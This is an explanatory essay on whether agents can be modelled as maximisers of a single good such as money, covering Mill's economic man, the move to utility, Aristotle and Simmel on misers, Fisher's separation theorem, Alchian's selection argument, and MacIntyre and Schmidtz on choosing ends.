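# Whether agents can be modelled as maximisers of a single measurable good such as money

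## What the economic man model says

Economic man, or *homo economicus*, is a model of a person as someone who seeks wealth and chooses efficient means to it. Nineteenth-century economists used it to work out how people would behave in trade and employment. Later economists kept the name and much of the reasoning but changed what the agent maximises from wealth to a number they call utility. People outside economics tend to merge the two versions into one doctrine, roughly that people want as much as possible of some single thing and that money is a reasonable proxy for it. Philosophers have objected that people want money for the sake of something else, and that nobody can weigh a friendship against a salary. How strongly these objections count against the model depends on what its defender meant, because "agents maximise one thing" can mean at least four things.

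### Mill's wealth-seeker

The model goes back to an essay that the English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill published in 1836 and reprinted in 1844 in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*. Mill wanted to define political economy, as economics was then called. He thought the usual definition, the science of the production, distribution and consumption of wealth, was far too broad, because the laws of producing corn alone would include the whole of agriculture. He therefore distinguished laws of matter, such as those that make seed germinate, from laws of mind, such as the one that makes people want food and therefore seek the means of getting it. He limited political economy to a few of the laws of mind. It treats a human being "solely as a being who desires to possess wealth" and who can judge which means to wealth work better than others. Mill formally defined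 it as the science of the laws that govern what happens in society when people work together to produce wealth, leaving aside any difference that their other aims make.

In this model, wealth includes more than money. It covers every useful or agreeable thing, such as bread or pianos, except things like air that people can have in unlimited quantity without labour.

Mill did not believe that people are like this, and he added that no political economist had ever been absurd enough to believe it. He made the assumption because, when several causes act together, an investigator has to learn what each would do alone before working out their joint effect. Astronomers, for example, needed the law of the force that draws a planet inward and the law of its motion along the tangent before they could explain its orbit. Economists cannot rely on experiment instead, because they will never find two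 nations alike in everything except their tariffs. They therefore assume a wealth-seeker, as a geometer assumes a line with length and no breadth, deduce what such a being would do, and then correct for what they left out. Mill called the omitted factors disturbing causes and compared them to friction in mechanics.

Mill also limited the method to areas of life where wealth is the main and acknowledged end. In those areas, the economist treats wealth "as if it were the sole end". Mill made no claim about the rest of human conduct. He meant the model as description rather than advice, because he classed political economy as a science, which states what happens, and not as an art, which gives rules for what to do.

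The most common complaint about the model, that people care about other things too, is therefore rather weak against Mill, who said so himself. But economists can excuse any failed prediction by blaming a "disturbing cause". Mill saw at least part of this danger and told economists to keep comparing their predictions with the record, because a mismatch is often the only sign of a cause they have overlooked, and sometimes shows that they started from the less important part of the facts. This suggests a fair test for any area of life. If corrections for other motives regularly outweigh the effect of pay, wealth is not the main aim there.

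### What else the wealth-seeker wants

Mill's economic man wants more than money. Persky (1995), in *The Ethology of Homo Economicus*, argues that early critics invented the single-minded figure they attacked, and that Mill's also desires leisure, luxury and sexual relations. O'Boyle (2007), in *Requiem for Homo Economicus*, takes from Persky a list of four interests: accumulation, leisure, luxury and procreation.

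The 1836 essay supports some items on the list more directly than others. Leisure and luxury appear explicitly. Mill allows two motives that oppose the pursuit of wealth, aversion to labour and the desire to enjoy costly indulgences now, because they always impede it, while other desires conflict with it only occasionally. The wish for a family belongs more to his working economics than to his definition. He mentions the principle of population, the thesis that human numbers tend to press on the food supply, as a correction so important that economists include it in their treatises even though this makes their work less scientifically strict.

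Critics of the model gave it its name. *The Birth of Homo Œconomicus* (Bee and Desmarais-Tremblay, 2022) traces "economic man" to an 1874 review by the American economist Francis Walker, and the Latin form to the French Catholic economist Claudio Jannet, who used it in 1878 to deny that such a creature had ever existed. Around the same time, the German reformer Adolf Held complained that the old school explained economic action by egoism alone. Bee and Desmarais-Tremblay point out, however, that Mill never called the wealth-seeker selfish.

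Scholars still disagree about whether selfishness belongs in the model. Hudík (2015), in *Homo Economicus and Homo Stramineus*, argues that it was never at the core, and treats contrary remarks by a few economists of the 1870s and 1880s as slips or as a passing view. Urbina and Ruiz-Villaverde (2019), in *A Critical Review of Homo Economicus from Five Approaches*, put individualism first among the model's five features, but allow that their economic man may care about others so far as it affects his own welfare. This disagreement matters little to whether agents maximise one thing, because someone who wants as much money as possible in order to give it to a hospital is a pure money-maximiser without being selfish.

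### From wealth to utility

Mill's shorthand for economic man is incomplete. It describes someone who gets the greatest amount of goods with the smallest quantity of labour, but these aims conflict, because the smallest quantity of labour is none, which earns almost nothing. The model also has to specify how much extra wealth makes up for an extra hour of work.

William Stanley Jevons, an English economist of the next generation, filled the gap by going back to pleasure and pain. If the pleasure from goods and the pain of work are quantities of one kind, a person can weigh one against the other. According to the formula that Hudík credits to Jevons, people work until the pain of a little more labour equals the benefit from what it earns. The agent's goal is now pleasure, and wealth is one way to get it.

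Mill's father, James Mill, had described people in much this way in 1820, when he wrote that they desire pleasure and relief from pain as ends, and wealth and power as the principal means. Philosophers call something a *final end* if it is wanted for its own sake and not only for what it brings, and an *instrumental good* if it is wanted for what it brings, as money usually is. The classical economist Nassau Senior, whom Hudík quotes, thought everybody wants money because it is instrumental. Money is "abstract wealth", which its owner can spend on ambition, vanity, idleness or kindness.

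Economists soon dropped pleasure from the model. Francis Edgeworth, a follower of Jevons, described man as a pleasure machine, but economists could not agree on whether pleasure can be measured. Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist, concluded in 1900 that they did not need to settle the question. As Bee and Desmarais-Tremblay recount, he started from the fact that people choose. If an ascetic prefers ten strokes of the whip to a good dinner, an economist can work from that preference without supposing that the blows please him more. Economic man became a machine that always makes the same choices in the same circumstances.

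After Pareto, John Hicks and Roy Allen showed in 1934 that the theory of demand needs only an agent who can rank the alternatives. In 1938, Paul Samuelson put the requirement in terms of observable behaviour, requiring that an agent who picks one option when a second is available not pick the second on another occasion when the first is available. By then Philip Wicksteed and Lionel Robbins had denied that there is any distinctively economic motive. Utility remains in this theory only as a *utility function*, which assigns numbers to options so that the preferred option gets the higher number. Representation theorems state when such a function exists.

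As the model came to cover more behaviour, it assumed less about motives. Mill made a strong assumption about motives but applied it only to the parts of life where wealth is the main end. Urbina and Ruiz-Villaverde list universality among the features of the modern version and cite the Chicago economist Gary Becker, who held that the economic approach applies to all human behaviour. Evidence that parents, monks or volunteers are not after money counts for little against either version, because Mill made no claim about such people and Becker did not claim that they want money.

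### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who holds that agents maximise one thing may be making any of these claims:

1. One motive: the agent acts only from the desire for money.
2. One ultimate good: whatever is worth having is worth having for the sake of a single kind of good, such as pleasure.
3. One measure: there is a unit that states how much value any good contains, whatever kind of good it is.
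4. One ranking: for every two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

Suppose Ruth, who has trained as both an accountant and a teacher, has two job offers. The accounting job pays 70,000 a year and the teaching job 45,000. The hours, town and security are the same, so the jobs differ only in pay and the work itself. She takes the teaching job.

If money were Ruth's only motive, she would have gone to the accountants, and anyone who knew the two salaries could have predicted it. She didn't, so the one-motive claim is false of her. It is still somewhat useful as a hypothesis in Mill's manner, because an observer who starts from it can infer that something else outweighed 25,000 a year and look for what it was.

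Ruth's choice is not evidence against *value monism*, the view that there is only one ultimate good. Its rival, *value pluralism*, is the view that there are several kinds of good, none reducible to the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, pluralists also deny that these values reduce to some further "supervalue". The most familiar monists are hedonists, who think that only pleasure is good for its own sake. A hedonist can say that Ruth expects more pleasure from thirty years of teaching than from thirty years of accounts plus whatever the extra money would buy. To refute the hedonist, a critic would have to show that something in the teaching job, perhaps a child's learning to read, is good apart from any pleasure it gives to anyone. Ruth's behaviour cannot show that, because monism is a view about what is good, and people may pursue things that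 are not good. It is unclear whether John Stuart Mill was a monist. He ranked some pleasures as higher in kind than others, and Mason (2023), in *Notes to Value Pluralism*, allows that he may have meant the higher and the lower as separate basic values.

With a common measure, Ruth could add up the value of each job. Suppose accounting scores 70 for its pay and 10 for the work, while teaching scores 45 and 50. The totals are 80 and 95, so she teaches. A pluralist can accept this calculation, since lead and feathers can both be measured in kilograms without being the same substance. Even a monist who believes that only pleasure is good may doubt that a quiet evening and a successful lesson each contain a definite number of units of pleasure. Mill wrote of adding and subtracting causes, but this doesn't settle whether a person's motives share a unit, because he proposed to add the effects of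 motives on society. An economist can count how many graduates enter each trade without showing that the motives of any one graduate share a unit.

The one-ranking claim involves less arithmetic but covers far more than the two offers. To satisfy it, Ruth must prefer one option or be indifferent for every pair of lives open to her, including teaching at 45,000 and accounting at 90,000, or at 200,000. Economists call such preferences *complete*. (The standard theory also requires her preferences to be transitive: if she prefers a first option to a second and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third.) Complete preferences require neither a unit of measurement nor a single good that all the options supply, and Pareto's ascetic could have them. Ruth's preferences would be incomplete if she neither preferred one of the two jobs nor was indifferent between them.

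Refuting one of these claims need not refute the others. The objection that money is only a means counts against treating it as anyone's final end, but it does not affect hedonism or the claim that preferences are complete. The claims are still partly connected. An agent who wanted only money would have a complete ranking of jobs by salary, at least where the salaries are certain, and so would an agent who scored every good in one unit and always took the larger total. If Ruth has no ranking of her two jobs, she is neither of these agents. Pleasure might still be the only thing that is good in itself, provided that it does not come in amounts she could always compare.

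## Whether money can be a final end

Mill gave economic man a desire for wealth and the skill to satisfy it, but did not say what the wealth was for. Most people who want money want to do something with it. Some writers, starting with Aristotle, have argued that pursuing gain makes sense only for someone who has further ends, which Mill's model does not supply.

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle quickly rejects wealth as the good that a whole human life should aim at, because it is "merely useful as a means to something else". He thinks pleasure and virtue are better candidates, since people choose them for their own sake, although he rejects these too. He also criticises the money-maker's way of life, but translators disagree about what he means. In one English version such a life is "quite contrary to nature". In another, *The Nicomachean Ethics of Aristotle*, it is "undertaken under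 compulsion", which suggests somebody who works out of necessity rather than from perverse tastes. Both versions give the same argument from usefulness.

Aristotle accepted that an activity can aim at wealth. His *Nicomachean Ethics* opens with a list of arts and their ends, in which health is the end of medicine and wealth is the end of economics, by which he meant household management. A shopkeeper can spend all day trying to make money, but do it for the sake of her daughters.

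### Aristotle on acquisition without limit

In *Politics*, Aristotle argues that wealth's usefulness limits how much of it is needed. He defines riches as "a number of instruments" for use in a household or a state. No craft needs unlimited instruments, because the job determines their number and size. Doctors want as much health as possible, but only as much medicine as it takes to produce it. If wealth is an instrument, the good life determines how much is enough, and somebody who keeps accumulating beyond that has started to treat wealth as an end.

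Aristotle explained the mistake by distinguishing two ways of getting wealth. A household manager acquires the food and stores that the family needs, and then stops. A trader exchanges goods for coin, and nothing in the trade itself gives him a reason to stop. Both handle the same coins, so people drift from one into the other. Aristotle thought they did so because they cared about living rather than living well, and because they equated the good life with bodily pleasures, which cost money. Some people end up using even medicine or generalship mainly to get rich. But coin is a poor substitute for what it buys, as Midas found when his prayer turned his food into gold. Aristotle thought lending at interest was the worst case, because it makes money out of money, which people invented for exchange.

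Wealth is useful as a means, but a means has a limit only if its end has one. A woman who wants to rid the world of malaria could use all the money she is ever likely to get, and so could a man with the boundless desires that Aristotle describes. DesRoches (2014), in *On Aristotle's Natural Limit*, argues that Aristotle's natural limit on wealth comes from his ethics. S. Todd Lowry had argued that the limit holds only while people seek money to buy goods for use, and Joel Kaye had denied that Aristotle recognised a natural limit at all. DesRoches replies that the limit depends on what a flourishing human life requires, not on what a particular owner wants, so it still applies when a bad manager exceeds it. Trade that serves the household's needs falls within the limit.

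DesRoches also argues that, on Aristotle's view, nobody could flourish in a life devoted to making money. Such a life belongs with the life of pleasure, shows a vice of excess, and tends to crowd out friendship and independence. This argument relies on a substantial theory of the human good. Economists who take people's desires as given have no such theory, so they have no grounds for telling anyone that he has too much money.

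### The argument without Aristotle's ethics

A more modest version of the argument needs no view about how people should live:

1. Economic man prefers more wealth to less.
2. Wealth consists of many kinds of things, or of money that exchanges for them.
3. When two holdings consist of different things, or of money that buys different things, nobody can say which is larger without giving the things weights.
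4. For any particular person, the right weights depend on what he or she wants the things for.
5. The model does not specify what the person wants them for.
6. So the model does not determine, by itself, what economic man will choose.

The first two premises come from Mill. The third seems to fail when everybody faces the same market prices, because a sum of money is then a reasonable measure of how much a person can have, and nobody needs to ask what the money is for. Prices do not settle the matter when they differ from place to place.

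Suppose someone has to work in one of two towns and spend her wages where she earns them.

| | Town P | Town Q |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 100 | 120 |
| Price of a book | 2 | 4 |
| Price of a bottle of wine | 5 | 4 |
| Books, if she buys only books | 50 | 30 |
| Bottles, if she buys only wine | 20 | 30 |

A book buyer is richer in P and a wine buyer is richer in Q. If a friend advised them both to go wherever they would be richer, each would have to consult her own tastes to follow the advice. The same is true of people who want some of each. Anyone who wants more than five books for every four bottles does better in P, and anyone who wants fewer does better in Q.

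Statisticians who compare real wages meet the same difficulty and avoid it by choosing a typical basket of goods. Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, did not object to calculating totals such as national income, but he insisted in a later preface that such totals involve assumptions which are "essentially conventional in character".

The example does not show that ends always matter. If wine cost 3 in P, wages there would buy 33 bottles, and P would make book buyers, wine buyers and people who buy both richer. Even at the original prices, somebody who never buys anything can easily choose Q, because it pays 20 more.

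### Ends from outside economics

Several economists accepted that ends have to come from outside the model and did not think this an objection to economics. Wicksteed (1910), in the introduction reprinted as *Wicksteed on the Psychology of Choice*, described economic relations as a machine that people use to accomplish their purposes, whatever these may be. A baker bakes for customers whose purposes don't concern him, because he can use their money to get other people to serve his own purposes. The machine does not "dictate our purposes or supply our motives". Wicksteed therefore wanted economists to study economic relations instead of looking for economic motives, and he was happy to abandon economic man.

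Robbins built the same idea into his definition of economics as the study of how people use scarce means that have alternative uses. He described making money as "merely the intermediate stage between a sale and a purchase". He imagined a community of pleasure-seekers who become ascetics after hearing a preacher like Savonarola, the reforming friar of Renaissance Florence. Economists could apply the same theory to the converts, whose changed demand would lower the rent of vineyards and raise the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches.

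He kept economic man as a simplification for transactions in which all the means are on one side and all the ends on the other. It does not fit a man who pays a little extra for bread because he likes the baker, since the baker's happiness is one of his ends. It does fit a trustee, because she must get the best terms for the estate and may not favour a dealer she likes. She is not acting out of greed, and the money is not hers. Aristotle tells a similar story about the philosopher Thales, whose critics took his poverty as proof that philosophy was useless. Thales foresaw a large olive harvest, hired all the olive presses in winter when nobody else was bidding, and let them out at his own price when the harvest came. For one season he behaved like economic man to show that philosophers could be rich if they wanted to be.

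Robbins also pointed out that the usual predictions of economics do not require anyone to be a wealth-seeker. If a government pays producers a bounty on each unit of a product, output will tend to rise as long as money plays some part, even a small one, in their decisions and the bounty is big enough for them to notice.

Knight (1922), in *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, was less comfortable with the implications of this view. He agreed that people generally prefer more wealth to less, but only because "wealth" in this sense is "merely an abstract term covering everything which men do actually (provisionally) want". In the two towns, a book buyer who goes to P has chosen more wealth in this sense, and so has a wine buyer who goes to Q. If the supposed book buyer had gone to Q, an observer could have concluded that she wanted wine. Knight accepted that such a law covers only the form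 of conduct and almost none of its content. He also called these wants provisional. A chess player acts as if nothing in life were more important than capturing the opponent's pieces, but usually knows that this is not so, and Knight thought that most civilised conduct is similar.

Defenders of economic man therefore have to choose between two meanings of "wealth". If it means money, the claim that people always prefer more of it is definite, but false of people like Ruth, who turned down 25,000 a year. If it means whatever people want, the claim is true of nearly everyone but predicts very little until someone specifies what they want.

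### The miser

Robbins held that money is only a means to something else, with one exception: the miser, a "psychological monstrosity" who wants to accumulate without end. He thought economists could ignore misers and assume, as a first approximation, that everyone else wants to hold a fixed amount of purchasing power. If each coin bought half as much, people would hold twice as many coins. The rarity of misers is a good reason to leave them out of a theory of demand, but anyone arguing that money cannot be a final end still has to account for them.

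Mill took the miser more seriously in *Utilitarianism*. He held that money is at first no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and is worth only what it will buy. But people associate it so strongly with the things it buys that many come to want it for itself. Mill observed that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires it might satisfy fade. This is fairly good evidence that some people want money for itself, since a desire for money that depended wholly on those other desires should fade with them. Mill concluded that money has become part of such people's happiness.

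G. E. Moore attacked this conclusion in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and a coin is not a pleasure. Moore accused him of blurring the difference between a means to an end and a part of that end, and of confusing what people desire with what is desirable. The criticism damages Mill's attempt to fit the miser into hedonism. If the miser hoards because he enjoys owning coins, pleasure is his end and the coins are a means to it, though an odd one because he doesn't have to spend them. If he would want the coins even without the enjoyment, he wants something other than happiness. Either way, Mill was right that some people come to desire money apart from anything it can buy.

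In *Philosophy of money*, the German sociologist Georg Simmel described a purer case. Not every miser, he thought, gloats over possible purchases. The purest miser wants only the money and does not even imagine spending it. He enjoys the power that stored money represents, and he would lose that power by using it. Simmel distinguished this avarice from the thrift of people who save string and burnt matches. Some people who find it painful to part with a sheet of writing paper will give away a hundred marks without hesitation, because they care about things rather than money.

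He also argued that the pure miser is safe from a common disappointment. Most things differ from what the buyer imagined, but money has no qualities to discover, so it cannot disappoint someone who only wants to have it. It disappoints those who pursued a fortune believing it would make them happy.

The miser is a counterexample to the claim that everyone wants money for the sake of something else, but he does not easily escape the problem of weights. If he counts coins, he will prefer Q, but he should also be delighted when a government replaces every old coin with a hundred new ones, each worth a hundredth as much. If that would not please him, he must be counting purchasing power, and then he has to specify which goods he measures it by, because his hoard buys more books in P and more wine in Q. Simmel's miser, who enjoys power, seems to be in this position. He could adopt a standard basket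 of goods, but he would have no reason of his own to prefer one basket to another.

### A program that only accumulates

A trading program is a clearer example of an agent whose final end is money than a human miser, who on Mill's account began by wanting what money buys and may still want it. Suppose a firm writes a program that buys and sells shares, ranks strategies by the dollars they leave in a single account, and contains no instructions for spending any. The firm's owners want the dollars for something, which helps to explain why the program exists, but no further end enters the calculation by which it selects trades. If an agent's final end is whatever its choices promote for no further reason, this program's final end is money. Anyone who doubts that a program wants things can still accept that a system can consistently act only to accumulate money.

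However, the programmers need to tell the program more than "get as many dollars as possible". One strategy may be ahead after a year and behind after ten, so they have to choose a date, or a way of weighing one date against another. They also have to choose an attitude to risk. Suppose the program can repeatedly stake its whole balance on a bet with a 60 per cent chance of doubling it and a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. Each bet raises the expected balance by a fifth, so a program that maximises the expected balance always accepts. After twenty bets the expected balance is about 38 times the original sum, but the chance that any money is left is about 1 in 27,000. A person would probably settle questions of date and risk by thinking about what the money was for. The programmers can simply pick a date and an attitude to risk, and the program will run even if nobody has decided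 what the money is for.

So an agent whose only end is money is possible. Whether such an agent is irrational depends on whether reason can criticise ends. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises thought it could not. He wrote that a Buddhist monk who seeks poverty is exactly as rational as someone who wants to be as rich as Croesus. Laera (2025) quotes this remark in *Value neutrality and the question of ends in teleological economic definitions* and objects that it is less neutral than it looks, because anyone who places ultimate ends beyond reason has already taken a philosophical position about what reason can do. The objection is fair, but it only reopens the question and does not show that the miser is irrational.

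Some misers go wrong by their own standards. A man who says he is saving for his old age, and at ninety still refuses to heat the house, is failing at something he set out to do. Aristotle's household manager who drifts into hoarding makes the same kind of mistake. Simmel's pure miser and the program do not, because they have no further purpose to fail at. A critic would need a premise like Aristotle's about what is worth wanting to call them irrational. Without one, the argument shows only that they are unlike most people, who want money in order to spend it, give it away or feel safe.

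### When the owner's ends do not matter

Ordinary people want money for other things. The best defence of the economic model is that, even so, people with quite different ends should make the same choice in an important range of decisions. The American economist Irving Fisher published this result in 1930, and economists now call it the separation theorem.

Suppose a landowner can use her land in a way that pays 100 now or in a way that pays 121 a year from now, and she can borrow or lend at 10 per cent. Even if she is impatient, the later payment gives her more to spend today, because she can borrow 110 now and the 121 will be exactly enough to repay the loan with interest.

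| When the owner wants to spend | With 100 now | With 121 next year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything now | 100 | 110 |
| Everything next year | 110 | 121 |
| Equal amounts in both years | 52.38 a year | 57.62 a year |

The result holds for any pattern of spending, not only these three. A project that pays *a* now and *b* next year has a present value of *a* + *b*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the rate of interest. The owner can borrow or lend to exchange those payments for any others with the same present value. The 121 has a present value of 110, so it allows her every spending plan that 100 would allow, and more. She does at least as well with the larger present value whether she wants books or wine, this year or next.

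Smith (1996), in *Fisher Separation and Project Valuation in Partially Complete Markets*, describes the Fisher separation theorem as splitting one large problem into two smaller ones. The investor first chooses the production plan with the highest present value, then borrows or lends to suit her preferences. The first step requires no knowledge of those preferences, so investors with different preferences can hire the same manager. HET Website's *Irving Fisher's Theory of Investment* adds that the best investment is also independent of how the firm finances it. A post at Econlib, which quotes the economist Jack Hirshleifer's 1970 textbook, draws on the theorem to advise people to use productive activities to maximise wealth, to use that wealth for whatever gives them utility, including charity, and not to mix the two.

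The same reasoning weakens the example of the two towns, which assumed that people spend their wages where they earn them. If they can travel and carry money between the towns at no cost, everyone should work in Q. The wine buyer buys 30 bottles there, and the book buyer takes her wages of 120 to P and buys 60 books. People who can all trade at the same prices will agree about which income is larger, whatever they want to buy.

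This is a strong reply to the argument that the model leaves out something essential. It also explains why textbooks treat households and firms differently. Ianulardo and Stella, in *Theoretical and ethical reductionism and the neglect of subjectivity in economics*, cite a summary of the neoclassical approach in which individuals maximise utility and firms maximise profits. Given the separation theorem, economists can accept both assumptions without supposing that shareholders value money for its own sake.

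### Where the separation breaks down

The theorem requires free borrowing and lending at a single rate. Puu and Ruiz (2008) note that the separation disappears when the two rates differ. Suppose the landowner's bank charges borrowers 25 per cent and pays savers 5 per cent. An owner who wants to spend now can borrow only 96.80 against next year's 121, so she should take the 100. An owner who is happy to wait should choose the 121, because saving the 100 would give him only 105 next year. A manager would therefore need to know when the owner wants to spend the money. Poor people often cannot borrow cheaply, so their choice of how to earn money can depend heavily on when they need it.

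Risk causes a similar problem. Smith explains that the theorem extends to risky projects if investors can hedge every risk by trading securities that offset it. The owner of an oil field can protect herself against a fall in the price of oil by trading futures, but she cannot do the same for drilling costs or disappointing production. If some risks cannot be hedged, a project's value depends on the investor's beliefs and preferences, so a cautious owner and a bold one can reasonably disagree about whether to drill. Smith recovers part of the separation under special assumptions about preferences, which make the production decision depend on investors' attitudes to risk but not on their patience.

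Even with perfect markets, the theorem helps only with ends that money can buy. Robbins discusses a railway company that decided not to demolish Stratford House, a sixteenth-century half-timbered building in Birmingham, to make room for sidings. In a paper written on that occasion, Sir Josiah Stamp argued that attention to beauty increases material welfare in the long run. Robbins doubted that anyone could count on this, because sometimes "it is either bread or a lily". The case is a problem for the advice to maximise wealth first and pursue other ends afterwards, because a company that demolished the house and banked the profit could not later buy it back at any price. Owners who want the house to stand have to take that end into account in the production decision.

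Ruth's choice between accounting and teaching depends on the same condition. If she wants children to learn to read, she could take the accounting job and give the extra pay to a school, which might well do more for their reading. If she wants to teach them herself, she can't buy that with an accountant's salary.

The theorem also assumes that people do not care how they make their money, though Robbins knew that they often do. A worker may enjoy one kind of work more than another, and a property owner may feel proud or ashamed of how a tenant uses the building. In such cases people have ends in earning money as well as in spending it, so maximising money first can be a mistake. The assumption is more likely to hold for investments than for jobs, because a shareholder, unlike a worker, can stay away from the factory. For this reason economists since Adam Smith have described workers as comparing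 the *net advantages* of occupations, meaning everything that makes an occupation attractive or unattractive, including pay.

### Why firms may look like profit maximisers

The separation theorem shows what managers should do for owners who meet its conditions, but managers often have aims of their own and may not do it. Armen Alchian, another American economist, gave a different reason for expecting firms to behave roughly like profit maximisers in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He doubted that firms could maximise profit even if they tried, because under uncertainty each action has a range of possible profits and there may be no best action. But firms that keep making losses close, while profitable ones grow and attract imitators. Economists can therefore predict which kinds of firm will become common without knowing what the people in them were trying to achieve.

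Alchian compared firms to motorists who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. If only one road has petrol stations, eventually the only cars still moving will be on that road. Those drivers had no foresight, although an onlooker might admire them for it. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the traffic will change even though no driver has changed his mind.

This kind of selection is weaker than it may sound. As Alchian said, a firm needs positive profits to survive, not the largest possible profits. In a very competitive market the gap between the two may be small, and an owner who gives up much profit for another end will soon make losses. A monopolist can give up more profit and still survive. An owner can also cover losses with money from elsewhere, as rich newspaper proprietors have sometimes done. And the argument does not carry over from firms to people, since living on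 45,000 a year will not eliminate Ruth as losses can eliminate a firm.

Among investors, though, selection may favour the miser. Suppose two investors start with the same amount and both earn 10 per cent a year, but one spends half of each year's gain and the other spends nothing. After fifty years, the one who spends nothing has about ten times as much as the other. Pure accumulators, human or automated, could therefore come to own a large share of a market's capital while remaining a very small share of its investors.

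## Choosing an amount and choosing a kind of activity

A pure accumulator, such as the miser or the trading program, has a fixed measure of doing well and only has to work out which option will leave more money. When Ruth chose between accounting and teaching, she was also choosing what to try to do. As an accountant she would have done well if her clients' books were accurate, and as a teacher she does well if the children learn to read.

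In a *choice of amount*, the agent already has a good to pursue and a standard of success, and the options differ in how much of the good they will yield. In a *choice of kind*, the agent decides what to pursue and what will count as success. A farmer who compares two varieties of wheat by their yield per hectare is choosing an amount. If he considers selling the farm to become a priest, he is choosing a kind, and yield per hectare won't help him decide.

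A runner who picks the training plan that will make her fastest is choosing an amount, although the good is speed rather than money. So is an investor who buys bonds because they will leave him richer than shares, although bonds and shares are different kinds of asset. Someone choosing between kinds of activity may still be able to rank them, since the farmer may be sure that he would rather be a priest. Critics of economic man think that a theory of maximising suits choices of amount but misdescribes choices of kind. Economists reply that people choose kinds of activity by giving up amounts of other things, and that their theory handles this well.

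### Activities with no finishing line

The contrast owes much to Aristotle, who observed at the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that some ends are activities and others are the products of activities. Later in the book, he says that seeing is complete at every moment, whereas the building of a temple is complete only when the temple is finished. His test in the *Metaphysics* is whether someone who is doing a thing has already done it, which is true of seeing but not of building a house.

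Philosophers of action have mostly had activities like building in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, Candace Vogler regards it as the default view that all reasons for action are reasons of means and ends. On her own account, as the encyclopedia explains it, anyone who has a reason to do something nearly always has the reason that it is a step towards completing an action or a part of some larger whole, though they may have other kinds of reasons as well. A cook who obsessively goes on chopping nuts after finishing the salad is irrational, because the chopping is no longer a step towards anything. A walk with a friend has no such finishing point, but each stretch of it is still part of the walk.

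The difference shows in how people treat speed. A builder who finishes a temple in half the time has gained something, but a listener who plays a symphony at double speed has not heard it more efficiently. When someone wants an activity for itself, the time it takes is part of what she wants, so advice on getting the same result with fewer resources does not serve her aim.

Many activities do not fit neatly into either category. In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) mentions people who build model ships. They want a beautiful ship at the end, but would see no point in building one if it took only a moment to assemble. Similarly, Ruth wants the children to read, and she also wants to be the one who teaches them.

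### The child who plays for sweets

Playing well is different from playing a lot. In *After Virtue* (1981), the Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the difference with a clever seven-year-old who has no great wish to learn chess but badly wants sweets. An adult offers him 50 cents' worth for playing one game a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and plays so that winning is difficult but possible. As long as the child wants only the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it, because he gets the same sweets whether or not he wins fairly.

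MacIntyre hopes that the child will eventually find other reasons to play, in the analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity that chess calls for. These are *internal goods*, which people can get only by playing chess or a game very like it, unlike external goods such as sweets, money and prestige, which they can always get in some other way. Once the child plays for the internal goods, he defeats himself if he cheats. Other practices have internal goods too. *Missing the point?* (2026), a University of Edinburgh blog post, cites MacIntyre's example of portrait painting, whose internal goods include both excellent portraits and the life of a painter.

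MacIntyre gives two reasons for calling such goods internal. People can specify them only by talking about chess or similar games, and can recognise them only through the experience of taking part. He concludes that anyone without that experience is incompetent to judge them. This seems too strong, since plenty of people who play badly or not at all can follow a good commentary and see why a sacrifice was brilliant. But a weaker claim is enough to challenge a simple theory of choice, namely that before his first game the child cannot compare chess with sweets in terms he would accept a few years later.

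An internal good can still come in amounts. Chess players have numerical ratings, and a player who studies openings to raise hers is choosing an amount within chess. But the rating is only evidence of skill. If she bribed her opponents, her rating would rise without her getting any better at chess. Cheating is therefore a useful test of what someone wants. A teacher who cared only about test scores would be happy to alter the answers, but doing so would not help a teacher who wanted the children to read.

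### Working out what one wants

If choosing a kind of activity means choosing a standard, it is not obvious how anyone can do it rationally. Perhaps Ruth began with only a vague wish to do useful work. She could not look for the most efficient way to do it until she had decided whether useful work meant keeping small firms solvent or teaching children to read.

The philosopher David Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that Aristotle allowed for reasoning of this sort, even though Aristotle said that people deliberate about what is "toward the end" and not about the end itself. On Wiggins's reading, the phrase covers two relations. Something can be a means to an end, as a drug is a means of relieving pain, or it can be a part of the end or the whole of it. If Ruth's end is to do useful work, teaching would be that work, not a cause of her doing it later. Wiggins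 therefore takes Aristotle to have thought that finding and specifying an end is partly an intellectual problem, which people can get wrong.

A person can specify an end wrongly only if there is something to check the specification against. Henry Richardson's dissertation *Rational Deliberation of Ends* examines how a person can specify an end without doing so arbitrarily, and notes that their other ends, some of which conflict, bear on the answer. If Ruth wants useful work but also wants to be home in the evenings and hates paperwork, some kinds of useful work fit her other ends better than others.

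Schmidtz doubts that this amounts to reasoning about ends. A man who decides to run two miles instead of using his exercise bicycle has not asked whether exercise is worthwhile. Ruth, likewise, has taken for granted that she should be useful. To explain how people could choose something that they then pursue for its own sake, Schmidtz introduces the *maieutic end* (from the Greek word for midwifery), which people achieve by coming to have other ends. For example, a teenager called Kate wants to settle on a career but doesn't know which. She achieves that end by deciding to become a surgeon, and comes to care about surgery for its own sake.

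One objection is that if Kate took up surgery in order to have a career, surgery must be a means to having one. Schmidtz answers that people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another. He may have cultivated his love of writing because universities hire people who write, but he is unlikely to lose all desire to write on the day he retires. If Kate operates only for prestige, she loses her reason to operate when she stops caring about prestige. But her teenage wish to settle on a career can disappear without taking away her reason to operate, because she has already settled on one.

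Schmidtz suggests that Kate compare surgery with playing jazz guitar by asking how much each would give her to live for. The answer need not be the most important cause available, because someone may get more to live for from coaching children's football than from being overwhelmed by world hunger. It helps if a pursuit is demanding and she is good at it, which counts against the guitar, since her friends describe her playing as intolerable. If such considerations don't settle the choice, she should pick something and hope to grow into it, much as people who need a car pick one even when none is clearly the best.

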